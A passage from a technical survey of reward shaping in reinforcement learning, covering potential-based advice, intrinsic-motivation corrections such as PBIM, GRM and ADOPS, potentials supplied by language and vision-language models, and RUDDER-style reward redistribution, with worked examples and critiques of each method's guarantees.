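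Behboudian and colleagues give a counterexample in a 2-by-2 grid with γ = 0.3, a reward of 1 at the goal and a bonus of 1 for moves away from it. Agents trained with the converted bonus did not converge to the shortest route, even when they began by exploring at random half the time, but agents that added the current potential did.

But this correction made good advice useless. When the bonus rewarded moves toward the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents without advice. A positive bonus pushes Φ further below zero as training goes on. If an action's shaped value reflects an earlier potential of −0.1 and the current potential is −0.2, adding the current potential makes the action look 0.1 worse than it is. This error is largest for the actions the expert recommends.

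The uncorrected method did speed up learning when Behboudian and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 20-by-20 grid. An agent can apparently benefit from the converted bonus before learning to exploit it, but nothing guarantees its policy will stay good.

### Advice that fades

Behboudian and colleagues' own method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and learns Φ separately from the negated advice. It then chooses the action with the largest

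Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. The advice affects which actions the agent tries, but it never enters the agent's estimates of the task's values.

Suppose the agent in the corridor has learned the optimal task values, and Φ for stepping left from state 3 is still −1.053. The agent prefers to step left while 0.81 + 1.053ξ is greater than 1. With C = 50, ξ takes 41 episodes to fall below the threshold of about 0.18. Once ξ is zero, the agent follows the task values alone, and the usual convergence results apply.

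With PIES, the agent found the shortest route in the 2-by-2 grid despite bad advice, and it learned slightly faster with good advice. Good advice helped more in the 20-by-20 grid and in pole balancing. But the researchers matched C to the quality of the advice, using 5 for the bad advice in the small grid and 50 for the good. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose C this way. If ξ reaches zero too early, the agent has to learn the rest of the task without the advice.

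### Taking the bonus back

An agent that earns a curiosity bonus for observations it cannot predict may stay in front of a screen that shows random images, a flaw known as the "noisy TV" problem. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) removes this incentive by taking back every bonus before the episode ends.

The theory relaxes the rule that the potential must be zero at the end. If an episode ends at time N, the shaping rewards from time t onward add up to

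γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φ_t

Forbes and colleagues prove that the optimal policies stay the same if the expected value of this whole expression does not depend on the action at time t. Individual terms may depend on that action as long as their effects cancel.

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) meets this condition by paying the bonuses as usual until the last move and then subtracting all of them. It divides each bonus by γ once for every step since the agent received it, to make up for discounting. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) can spread the subtractions over the episode. If F_i is the original bonus at step i, the agent receives

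F′_t = F_t − the sum over i ≤ t of γ^(i−t) · m(t, i) · F_i

where m(t, i) is the share of the bonus from step i that the program subtracts at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and the program must not subtract a bonus before paying it.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent walks straight through the corridor, earning curiosity bonuses of 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.1 on its four moves.

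| Move | Original bonus | PBIM: subtract everything on the last move | GRM: subtract each bonus one move later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.111 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.359 | −0.222 |
| Discounted total | 0.335 | 0 | 0 |

On the last move, both methods cancel that move's own bonus. PBIM also subtracts 0.1/0.9³ + 0.2/0.9 = 0.359. Just before the third move, the PBIM rewards still to come add up to −0.1/0.81 = −0.123, which is the remaining deduction for the first bonus. The agent cannot change this total, because PBIM will cancel any further bonus it collects.

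The proof assumes that a bonus does not depend on actions the agent takes after receiving it. Most curiosity bonuses satisfy this, but empowerment does not, because a state's empowerment depends partly on how much the agent's later actions can influence what happens. Forbes and colleagues also prove that GRM can reproduce any potential-based reward that meets their condition.

Bonuses that are always cancelled by a later penalty can still help because the agent learns about the bonuses before it learns about the penalty. PBIM delays the penalty as long as possible. This can make the final moves look bad at first and discourage the agent from finishing, so a normalised version subtracts the average bonus from each bonus. The penalty also depends on which bonuses the agent has collected, so it looks like noise to an agent that observes only its position. In small grid worlds and a cliff-walking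 task, the methods kept agents from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training.

Long episodes create a more serious problem. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 leads to a penalty of about 620 after 640 steps and more than 10^19 after 4,500 steps.

### Correcting the bonus from the critic's estimates

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The curiosity bonus came from Random Network Distillation (RND), which trains one network to predict the output of a second network whose random weights stay fixed. The agent receives the prediction error as a bonus, which tends to be large in unfamiliar states.

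Episodes could last 4,500 steps, and the bonuses used a discount factor of γ = 0.99. PBIM produced final penalties of around 10^19, and the agent immediately learned to stand still. GRM worked best with its shortest delay, but subtracting each bonus one step later leaves little time for that bonus to guide the agent.

The researchers' alternative, ADOPS, lets some actions earn more from bonuses than others, as long as this does not change which actions are best for the task. It needs two critics, one for the task reward and one for the bonus. Let V_E and Q_E be the task values of the current policy, V_I its expected future bonuses, and F the original bonus. ADOPS compares the combined value of an action,

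Q_E + F + γV_I(next state)

with the policy's average, V_E + V_I. If Q_E is below V_E, the action is worse than average for the task, and ADOPS lowers its bonus if necessary to keep the combined value just below the average. If Q_E is at least V_E, ADOPS raises the bonus if necessary to bring the combined value up to the average. Otherwise it leaves the bonus unchanged.

In state 3 of the corridor, under the optimal policy and with no future bonuses expected, finishing is worth 1 and stepping left is worth 0.81. A bonus of 0.1 for stepping left raises its value to 0.91, which is still below 1, so the bonus can stay. A bonus of 0.3 would raise it to 1.11, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.19. The agent can keep this reduced bonus, whereas GRM would take back the whole bonus.

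The proof allows episodes that never end and doesn't restrict what the bonus depends on. It assumes exact values and a training algorithm that never settles on a policy when changing one action in one state would clearly be better. Real critics make errors, and ADOPS can reinforce them. Suppose the task critic values finishing from state 3 at only 0.7, stepping left at 0.81 and the policy's average at 0.75. ADOPS would then keep the combined value of finishing below the average. If the critic has never received a task reward and predicts zero everywhere, every action counts as at least average. ADOPS can then only raise bonuses, so it can't stop the agent from neglecting the task to pursue them.

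A variant called ADOPES gives the agent the ordinary bonus at first and gradually introduces the correction, because critics are usually least accurate early in training. The table compares the methods with RND alone, which had 20 runs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

| Method | Runs | Final task reward compared with RND alone |
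|---|---|---|
| PBIM, with and without normalisation | 1 each | No reward |
| GRM, normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| GRM, not normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| PIES | 20 | Lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher, with no p-value given |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |

ADOPS and ADOPES both outperformed PIES with p-values below 0.0001. The evidence that they improve on RND by itself is weaker, because Forbes and colleagues tried three versions and a p-value of 0.038 would not be significant after the usual correction for three comparisons.

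They also changed PIES to reduce the bonus itself to zero by halfway through training, instead of reducing its influence on action choice. Performance was good at first, fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. This shows that the agent still needed the bonus, but it is not a direct test of Behboudian and colleagues' method. The third version, ADOPES with half the original bonus, learned fastest, which suggests that the standard bonus was too large. The comparison did not include RND alone with half the bonus, so it is unclear how much of that speed came from the correction.

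### Potentials on what the agent knows

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to PBIM for a different reason. PBIM cancels the reward for learning something when the episode ends, even though what the agent learned is still useful in the next episode. They define the potential φ on the agent's entire history, which is every state, action and reward it has observed during training. The shaping reward is γφ(new history) − φ(old history), where φ might be the number of different states the agent has visited.

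The value of an agent's situation has two parts. The value of opportunity is the reward the agent could expect from its current state with only its initial knowledge. The value of information is how much more reward it can expect because of what it has learned since. A television showing random noise provides endless new observations but no value of information, so a potential based on the value of information would not reward watching it.

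Their stronger theorem concerns meta-reinforcement learning, in which an outer program trains a learning algorithm on many tasks to make it good at learning new ones. An added reward preserves the optimal learning algorithms for every distribution of tasks if and only if it is a difference of potentials on histories. The proof follows that of the 1999 theorem but has to account for task rewards also giving the agent information.

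They tested this on a task with two levers, one that gave a reward 10% of the time and another that gave it 90% of the time. The agent had ten pulls and did not know which lever was better. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever lever rewarded it first. With this potential, the outer program found a good strategy sooner than without shaping and still converged to the optimal one. When the researchers used the same number directly as a reward, the agent learned to stay with the first lever that rewarded it, even when this was the worse lever.

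For ordinary learning on a single task, Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker result. If the potential is bounded and never falls during training, then for any ε above zero, there is a time after which every policy that is optimal with shaping is within ε of the task's best possible return. Such a potential eventually has less than any given amount left to rise, so later policies can gain almost nothing by raising it. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

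In a task with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, the potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. Agents tried more levers with shaping than without it, and they still learned to pull the right one every time. After an agent has tried all 100, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 on every pull, whichever lever it chooses. This constant penalty is harmless here because the task never ends, but any constant penalty could favour short episodes in a task where episode length varies.

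In Mountain Car, reaching the hilltop ends the episode early. When PPO received the car's distance from the bottom of the valley as a direct bonus, it learned to avoid the goal and collect more of the bonus. Using that distance as an ordinary potential did not help, possibly because the car loses potential whenever it rolls back to gain speed. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training helped PPO learn to reach the goal sooner. The preference for short episodes may have contributed, but the task's own penalty of 1 per step also encourages short episodes.

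Many curiosity bonuses do not fit this theorem because they rise and fall. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting a prediction-error bonus into two parts. The first is an ordinary potential equal to a fixed model's prediction error in each state. The second is a potential over the agent's knowledge, equal to the best accuracy its learned model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions. The designer can replace the fixed model and the set of transitions between rounds of training, but not during an episode.

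### Exact, eventual and conditional guarantees

The guarantees for arbitrary bonuses differ in when they begin to hold and what they require. An exact guarantee holds throughout training.

| Guarantee | Method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | Converted advice with only the initial potential added back | – |
| Exact | Converted advice with the current potential added back | The agent adds Φ(s, a) whenever it compares actions |
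| Exact | PBIM and GRM | Episodes end, and bonuses do not depend on later actions |
| Exact | Potentials on knowledge, for learning across tasks | The potential depends only on the agent's history |
| Eventual | PIES | The weight on the advice reaches zero with enough training left |
| Eventual and approximate | Potentials on knowledge, for a single task | The potential is bounded and never falls |
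| Conditional on good estimates | ADOPS; ADOPES once its correction reaches full strength | Accurate critics and an algorithm that settles only on stable policies |

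## Potentials supplied by language and vision-language models

Large models are trained on text and images that include many descriptions of how people do things, so such a model may be able to estimate an agent's progress on a task without being shown a solution. In the methods below, a language model or a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, makes these estimates, and a separate learner, usually a robot or a game-playing agent, trains on them. Potential-based shaping seems well suited to unreliable estimates, because a wrong potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged as long as the theorem's conditions hold.

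### Reward code, scores and plans

Eureka and Text2Reward, two systems from 2024, ask a language model to write a program that computes the reward. The program runs at every step, and the designer queries the model again only to revise it. The program can return any reward, so nothing guarantees that the optimal policies stay the same, and the agent may learn exploits such as the circling in MiniGrid. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) recommends that designers either use a potential or explain why they need something more general. A designer who likes reward code could ask for a program that returns Φ instead of the reward.

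In a second design, the model scores states. Hounwanou and colleagues give it the current subgoal and a caption of the state, ask for a number from 0 to 1, and multiply that number by a constant to get Φ. *Reward-Zero* (2026) converts the goal and a detailed description of the scene into vectors and uses the cosine of the angle between them as Φ. The cosine measures how similar the two texts are in meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1.

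Models may be better at comparing two states than at scoring one. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven ready-made models on two sets of household and science tasks. The models identified which of two unfinished attempts had made more progress 92.5% of the time. They placed a single attempt correctly on a list of milestones 74.7% of the time, where guessing would succeed 15% to 20% of the time. Each milestone has a number, so the placement gives a potential, though the learner in that work is itself a language model. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, report that a 2025 study by Martin Klissarov and colleagues also got the best results from comparisons, using rewards learned from a model's preferences. In that study, direct scores missed too much in complex environments, and similarity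 measures matched the task poorly.

In a third design, the model writes a plan. Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, prompt a language model for K subgoals in order and a function that assigns each state a stage k from 1 to K. At step t of an episode of at most T steps, the potential is

Φ = −(t/T) · (1/k)

The potential falls as time passes and rises when the agent reaches a later stage. The agent learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts, so the program can compute all the shaping rewards without querying the model again. Gu and colleagues report that on four navigation tasks, the method had higher success rates and found shorter routes than other methods that learn from recordings.

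### A model that rates state 1 above state 3

Suppose a model rates the agent's progress in each state of the corridor. Good ratings for states 0 to 3 would be 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but this model mixes up states 1 and 3. The designer uses the model's ratings as potentials, sets the goal's potential to 0, and uses γ = 0.9.

| State | Φ | Shaping reward, right | Shaping reward, left | Optimal value of right | Optimal value of left |
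|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.675 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.3 | −0.75 | 0.06 | −0.094 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.275 | 0.175 | 0.4 | 0.229 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

In state 2, the agent earns a reward for the wrong move and a penalty for the correct one, moving right. Moving right is still worth 0.171 more than the wrong move, the same margin as in the original task.

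But the agent has to learn these values first. The greedy agent from the earlier comparison of potentials has a step size of 0.5 and happens to walk straight to the goal in its first episode. With the good ratings, it walks straight there again in the second episode, in 4 moves. Without shaping, it needs 13 moves on average. With the mixed-up ratings, it needs 36 moves in the second episode, mostly going back and forth among states 0, 1 and 2, then 6 in the third and 4 from the fourth onward. In a task with thousands of states, a similar mistake could mislead the agent for far longer, and the agent might not happen to reach the goal in its first episode.

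If the designer instead used each rating directly as the reward for entering a state, more training would not help, because from state 1, looping between states 1 and 2 would return 6.2 and finishing only 1.5. Even with the good ratings, looping between states 2 and 3 would return more than finishing.

### Learning a potential from pairs of images

Müller and Kudenko trained simulated robot arms on seven tasks. In four tasks from the Meta-World set, the arm opens a door, window or drawer, or presses a button. In the other three, set in a cluttered kitchen, it opens a microwave, flips a light switch or turns a burner knob. The task reward is 1 for each step the object is in its goal position.

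Every 4,000 steps, the program picks 20 random pairs of images from the agent's experience and asks a vision-language model which image is closer to a goal described in a sentence. A neural network then learns to give each image i a number r_i that fits the answers, on the assumption that the model prefers image i to image j with probability

exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

The program maps r to a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by 0.9 to get Φ, with Φ = 0 at terminal states. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so reaching the goal still earns a positive reward after shaping.

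The experiments compared this method with the task reward alone, a detailed human-designed reward, and RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned number directly as the reward. Each method had five runs per task. Shaping sped up learning over the task reward alone on every task, though only slightly for the drawer and the door. On the button task, it even beat the human-designed reward. RL-VLM-F did about as well as shaping on the window and microwave tasks but interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. These results fit the theory, since errors in the labels can change which policy is optimal under RL-VLM-F.

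The labels were poor. Müller and Kudenko compared 100 images per task with each other in both orders, and accuracy ranged from 48% for the drawer to 75% for the microwave. Always choosing the first image would score 49.5%. The model they used for Meta-World picked the second image at least 80% of the time.

Their figures also help explain how such labels can still be useful. On the window task, the model chose the first image in only 639 of 10,000 comparisons. If its judgement of a pair does not depend on the order, it picks the first image in exactly one of the two orders, so it judged at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs consistently. Its overall accuracy of 54.7% implies that at least 90% of those judgements were correct. The program presents pairs in random order, so the order-dependent answers tend to cancel out, leaving a small amount of good information. On the drawer task, the same calculation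 shows that the consistent judgements were wrong more often than right.

Shaping still seemed to help a little with the drawer, which is suspicious. In another experiment, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that took the correct labels and flipped a chosen share of them, with 20 runs per setting on the door task. Labels that were at least 60% correct sped up learning, and agents still learned the task when every label was wrong. Müller and Kudenko report that runs with less than 50% accuracy tended to do worse than the task reward alone early in training, but also that all shaped runs outperformed it. These results are consistent only if the less accurate runs caught up later.

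If wrong labels help, part of the benefit must come from something other than the model's knowledge. One possibility is optimism, since a potential that is positive everywhere works much like high initial value estimates. Another is the replay buffer, which held the last 200,000 transitions for the two methods that used a vision-language model and up to 1,000,000 for the other two. A run with a constant potential and the same buffer size would distinguish these explanations, but the experiments did not include one.

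### From progress estimates to shaping in Robo-Dopamine

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically to judge robots' progress, using about 3,400 hours of video of real robots, simulated robots and human hands. The model receives a description of the task, pictures of the task's start and finished state, and pictures from several cameras before and after some activity. It returns a percentage between −100% and 100%, called a hop. A positive hop is the share of the remaining work that the robot has completed, and a negative hop is the share of its earlier progress that it has lost.

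If progress stands at 0.4, a hop of 50% raises it to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. A hop of −25% then lowers it to 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525. Progress calculated in this way always stays between 0 and 1. But errors add up over a long chain of hops, so the program also estimates progress with one hop from the start picture and another from the picture of the finished task. Φ is the average of the three estimates. The robot's reward is

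success + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where success is 1 if Φ reaches 0.95 and 0 otherwise.

The judge was first adjusted to each new task using a single human demonstration. The table shows average success over ten simulated tasks and eight real ones, such as inserting a block, folding a towel and putting the cap on a pen. Episode counts show how many episodes each method needed to reach 80% of its own final success rate.

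| Training | Success in simulation | Episodes | Success on real robots | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating 50 demonstrations | 31.5% | – | 9.8% | – |
| Success reward only | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| With shaping | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

In simulation, shaping mostly saved time. On real robots, it also raised the final success rate by 27 percentage points.

Tan and colleagues then removed the potential-based form, and success on three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%. They explain that an agent rewarded for the plain difference Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) learns to reach a state that is good enough and stay there. This explanation is incomplete, because at a progress of 0.9, staying still earns nothing under the plain difference, while finishing earns another 0.1, so an agent certain to succeed would finish. Staying still becomes attractive only if an attempt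 can fail and undo earlier progress, which is likely in tasks that require millimetre precision. It is also unclear from the paper whether this version kept the success reward. If it did not, losing that reward could explain much of the drop.

The judge also decides when the task is complete, and the theorem does not cover that decision. If a scene wrongly scores 0.95, producing that scene counts as success, which changes the optimal policy. Tan and colleagues had the larger version of the judge sort 180 recorded attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. It was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5. That test used a different rule from the 0.95 threshold, so it does not measure how often training rewarded a false success. An optional safeguard gives new estimates less weight when the hops from the start and finish pictures disagree, as they often do in unfamiliar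 scenes.

### Which methods meet the conditions

All four methods with a full formula use the same discount factor γ in the shaping reward as in the return. They differ more in how they handle the ends of episodes and changing scores.

| Method | Potential at the end | Score for the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Kudenko | 0 | Fixed between updates of the network |
| Hounwanou and colleagues | Not set to 0 | Changes with the subgoal |
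| Gu and colleagues | −(t/T) · (1/K) at the goal | Changes with time |
| Tan and colleagues | Not set to 0 | Depends on the route |

Müller and Kudenko come closest to meeting the conditions. Their program recomputes the shaping rewards of all stored transitions after each network update, which avoids mixing old and new potentials. Their episodes end only at a time limit, and it is unclear from the definition whether that counts as a terminal state. This hardly matters for returns measured from the start of an episode, because after 500 steps at γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the weight of the leftover potential to less than 0.01.

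Hounwanou and colleagues prove that their shaping preserves the optimal policies, but their algorithm does not quite match the proof. It calculates the potentials before and after each move using the subgoal that was active before the move. Suppose the agent completes a subgoal in a state that scores 1 for that subgoal and 0.1 for the next one. With γ = 0.9, the agent receives 0.9 × 1 on arrival but gives back only 0.1 when it leaves, a net gain of 0.81 after discounting. This gain acts as a bonus for completing the subgoal, which can change which policies are optimal.

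*PlatoLTL* (2026), a method for tasks specified in formal logic, uses the correct form, γΦ(s′, q′) − Φ(s, q), where q and q′ are the stages of the task before and after the move. When scores restart for each subgoal, however, this form penalises the agent for completing one. With γ = 0.9, a move that completes a subgoal and takes the score from 0.8 to 0.1 earns 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.71. A designer can avoid this by adding 1 to the potential for every completed subgoal, so that the same move earns 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.19.

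Hounwanou and colleagues also checked their result on a three-state task, but they did not apply the terminal condition, which requires the potential to be zero at the goal. A potential of 1 everywhere else should have lowered the optimal value from 0.9 to −0.1. It fell only to 0.71 because the goal also kept a potential of 1. This gave the agent extra reward for finishing, so the optimal policy stayed the same, but a large enough negative potential at the goal would have changed it.

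The potential of Gu and colleagues is not zero at the goal either. This is harmless if moves are deterministic, because success still earns a positive return and arriving later is still worse. The potential also depends on time, which is a bigger problem unless the agent's state includes the time. In episodes of 100 steps, the potential of a stage-1 state is −0.1 at step 10 and −0.9 at step 90. An action that appears in the recordings only at step 90 therefore looks 0.8 better than one that appears only at step 10, in a task worth at most 1.

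In Robo-Dopamine, the same scene can have different potentials depending on the hops that led to it. The sum still telescopes if Φ is implemented as a dynamic potential, but the differences look like noise to a robot that sees only the scene. The proof also assumes that episodes never end. If a time limit is treated as a true ending and the final potential is not set to zero, the robot can get more reward by holding still. Suppose it has one move left, at a progress of 0.9 and with γ = 0.98. An attempt to finish succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise leaves progress at 0.2. Before subtracting the current potential of 0.9, which is the same for both choices, the expected return is 0.88 for holding still and only 0.73 for trying. Without shaping, it would be 0 for holding still and 0.3 for trying.

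Wang and colleagues, who train web agents, openly give up the guarantee. They argue that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical because the true potentials are unknown. However, the theorem does not require true potentials.

### Inconsistent scores and the cost of queries

A language model may give the same state a different score each time. Suppose its scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the program requests a new score both when the agent enters a state and when it leaves. The two scores for a state then don't fully cancel. Without discounting, the sum of the leftover differences over 100 steps has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is larger than a task reward of 1. The differences average out to zero, so the optimal policies stay the same, but the agent needs much more experience to learn one. Reusing the score from the agent's arrival, as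 the rule for dynamic potentials requires, removes these differences and halves the number of queries.

Hounwanou and colleagues switched shaping off in their only reinforcement learning experiment, so it provides no evidence about whether shaping helps or hurts. Shaping required two model queries per step, which would have taken too long. Their 14-billion-parameter model ran on an ordinary processor and took 1.3 hours to answer 92 planning queries, while a training run of 30,000 steps would have needed about 60,000 scores. They used the model only to supply subgoals, and the agent succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for PPO alone, over three runs each. The program never marked a subgoal as complete, because the model's wording did not match the phrases it checked for.

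Müller and Kudenko need only about 5,000 comparisons for a million steps, or one for every 200 steps, because the trained network scores everything in between. Batches of 10, 20 and 40 comparisons worked about equally well, but batches of 5 did worse. Robo-Dopamine's three estimates require up to three hops at every step. That was practical for about an hour of practice on a real robot, but Tan and colleagues say the judge's speed could be a bottleneck. Training the judge took 128 high-end graphics processors 8 days for the smaller version and 14 days for the larger one.

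Making a plan in advance takes the least computation, but the plan's quality then matters more because the model cannot correct it later. When Hounwanou and colleagues tested their planner on 20 MiniGrid tasks, its plans covered 54.8% of the human-written subgoals, and each plan added about five unnecessary ones.

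## Moving the final reward to earlier steps

Reward redistribution gives the agent the task reward earlier in the episode, whereas shaping adds other rewards to the task reward. In the best-known form of redistribution, after each step a model predicts the final reward from everything that has happened so far, and the agent receives the change in the prediction. Suppose a five-step episode ends with a reward of 10, and the predictions after each step are 2, 2, 8, 8 and 10. If the prediction starts at 0, the agent receives 2, 0, 6, 0 and 2. The third step gets the largest reward because it raised the prediction most, and the total is still 10.

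### Return equivalence

Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced this method in RUDDER. They call two tasks return-equivalent if the tasks differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return from the start of an episode in both. Return-equivalent tasks have the same optimal policies, because an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return from the start.

Redistribution meets a stricter condition because it preserves each episode's total reward, even if the predictions are bad. If the predictions were 9, 1, 1, 4 and 7, the steps would earn 9, −8, 0, 3 and 3, and the program would add a correction of 3 at the end to bring the total to 10.

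The argument assumes no discounting. Suppose plan A earns a reward of 10 and plan B earns 8, both on the fifth step. The predictor forecasts A's reward only on the fifth step, but forecasts B's on the first. With γ = 0.9, the original returns are 6.56 for A and 5.25 for B. After redistribution they are 6.56 and 8, so the worse plan now has the higher return. An algorithm that discounts should therefore set each step's reward to γ times the new prediction, minus the old one, which is the potential-based form.

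### The link to potential-based shaping

Without discounting, a designer can get exactly the same rewards from shaping by using the prediction as the potential and setting the potential to zero before the first step and at the end.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Shaping reward | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | −8 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses this construction to train a language model on conversations that are scored once, at the end. The reward for each turn before the last is the change in a potential, and the reward for the last turn is the score minus the sum of the earlier rewards.

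Arjona-Medina and colleagues treat potential-based shaping as a special case of redistribution. They argue that shaping can still be slow because it leaves the original reward at the end, whereas redistribution moves it to earlier steps. In the table, however, the potential lost on the last step cancels most of the final reward. They also mention that shaping with the exact value function can reduce the expected future reward to zero, so their objection applies mainly to potentials that predict the outcome poorly.

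A more lasting difference is that a return predictor can use the whole history, including the latest action, while the original shaping theorem needs a potential of the current state. In the earlier corridor, the final reward depends on a key from position 0, but the agent's state is only its position. One-step bootstrapping gave no credit for taking the key. A good predictor using the whole history would predict 1 as soon as the agent takes the key and 0 if it leaves the key behind. The agent then receives 1 or 0 for that first decision and nothing afterwards, so it can learn the key's value from an immediate reward.

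This is an example of what Arjona-Medina and colleagues call an optimal redistribution, in which the expected sum of future redistributed rewards is always zero. They prove that a redistribution is optimal exactly when the expected reward at each step equals the difference between two consecutive Q-values of the original task. The expected future sum is zero because a correct prediction already includes all the reward the agent can expect, so the prediction may rise or fall on the next step but does not change on average. The agent can then estimate how good an action is by averaging the redistributed rewards that directly follow it, without having to bootstrap.

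### RUDDER's predictor

The predictor still has to learn across the delay, but this is an ordinary prediction problem, with complete episodes as inputs and their returns as the correct answers. RUDDER trains an LSTM to predict the episode's return at every step. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps.

The program then calculates how much each step contributed to the prediction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered two methods that trace the final prediction back through the network, but these use information from later in the episode and can give very noisy rewards. They preferred to use the difference between consecutive predictions, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. An LSTM tends to make such errors because its prediction changes mainly when it stores something new. A network that made each prediction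 from the current state alone would make more independent errors, and each would become a false reward.

A predictor can also be accurate without giving credit to the right step. If the final state shows that the agent has the key, the network can predict the reward from that state alone and give no credit to the step where the agent picked up the key. RUDDER therefore gives the network the differences between consecutive states and actions, so the key appears in the input only when the agent picks it up. For Atari games, the input was the current frame and the difference between two consecutive frames.

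The program stores episodes with surprising outcomes in a separate buffer and trains more often on those whose outcomes it predicts worst, which matters when successes are rare.

Besides Trace-Back, the researchers tested RUDDER on a grid that contained a bomb. Defusing the bomb had a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode, while every move toward it carried a small immediate penalty. Over 100 trials, RUDDER learned significantly faster than Monte Carlo learning, Q-learning with eligibility traces and a tree-search method at every delay tested.

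The evidence from 52 Atari games is more mixed. With RUDDER added, PPO learned faster on average in 32 games and slower in 20, and its final scores were higher in 29 and lower in 23. If the two methods were equally good, RUDDER would still score higher in at least 29 games by luck about a quarter of the time, and each method had only three training runs per game. The gains were considerable in Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, which the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. In Bowling, where the researchers held back all rewards until the end, RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball into the pins.

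This pattern makes sense, since a predictor helps little when rewards already come promptly. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that training the LSTM takes extra time and that it struggles with very long sequences. In the Atari experiments, it processed chunks of 500 frames.

### Learning a reward for each step

Another way to divide a final score is to learn a reward for each state and action such that the rewards in an episode add up to its score. The training error for an episode is

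(score − sum of the predicted rewards)²

Computing this sum requires evaluating every step, which takes a lot of computation in long episodes. Randomized return decomposition, the method of Ren and colleagues, evaluates a random sample of K of the T steps and multiplies the sum over those steps by T/K. In their experiments, K was 64 and T was up to 1,000.

Sampling has a side effect. Suppose that one step in an episode of four earned the whole score of 4, and the model has learned this correctly. A sample of two steps includes the important one half the time, so the estimate is either 8 or 0, and the squared error is 16 even though the decomposition is perfect. If the model instead gives every step a reward of 1, every sample gives exactly 4. Ren and colleagues prove that sampling adds a penalty of

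T² × (variance of the predicted rewards within the episode) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

In the example, this equals 16 × 3 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 16. The penalty disappears when K = T. When K = 1 and all episodes have the same length, the best solution gives each action the average score of the episodes that contained it, divided by T.

Ren and colleagues consider the penalty useful because there are far fewer scores than steps, so many decompositions fit equally well. For example, if every successful episode contains both a key and a door, the scores don't determine how to split the reward between them. The penalty favours an even split. On simulated walking and running tasks, with 30 runs each, their method generally outperformed RUDDER and the other alternatives, and it usually did better with the penalty than with it subtracted.

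These tasks suited the method unusually well. The researchers had created the final score by adding up the simulator's own step rewards, so a correct decomposition existed, and steady running earns fairly even rewards. A task that depends on a single decision would be a harder test. The agent trains only on the learned rewards, with no correction at the end, so any error in their total can change which policy is optimal. The method therefore lacks RUDDER's guarantee, but it can reuse old episodes more easily. Ren and colleagues point out that RUDDER's long-term predictions are hard to learn and need episodes from the current policy.

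In *Latent Reward*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a language model's knowledge to narrow down the possible decompositions. They give GPT-4o a description of the task and of every number in the state, and ask for a program that turns those numbers into a few measures of performance. For a simulated humanoid that has to stand up, the measures included its height, its stability and how safely it controlled its joints. GPT-4o drafts several programs and combines them into an improved one. The system runs this program on sample states and sends any error messages back to GPT-4o until the program works. A small neural network then learns to turn the measures into step rewards that add up to the final score.

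The humanoid's state contains 376 numbers, which the programs reduced to an average of between five and six. These measures had an average correlation of 0.49 with the simulator's true step rewards, compared with 0.20 for the original numbers. In a pursuit game with six agents, the correlation was only 0.12. All of the programs ran when the error check was used, compared with between 0% and 40% without it, depending on the task.

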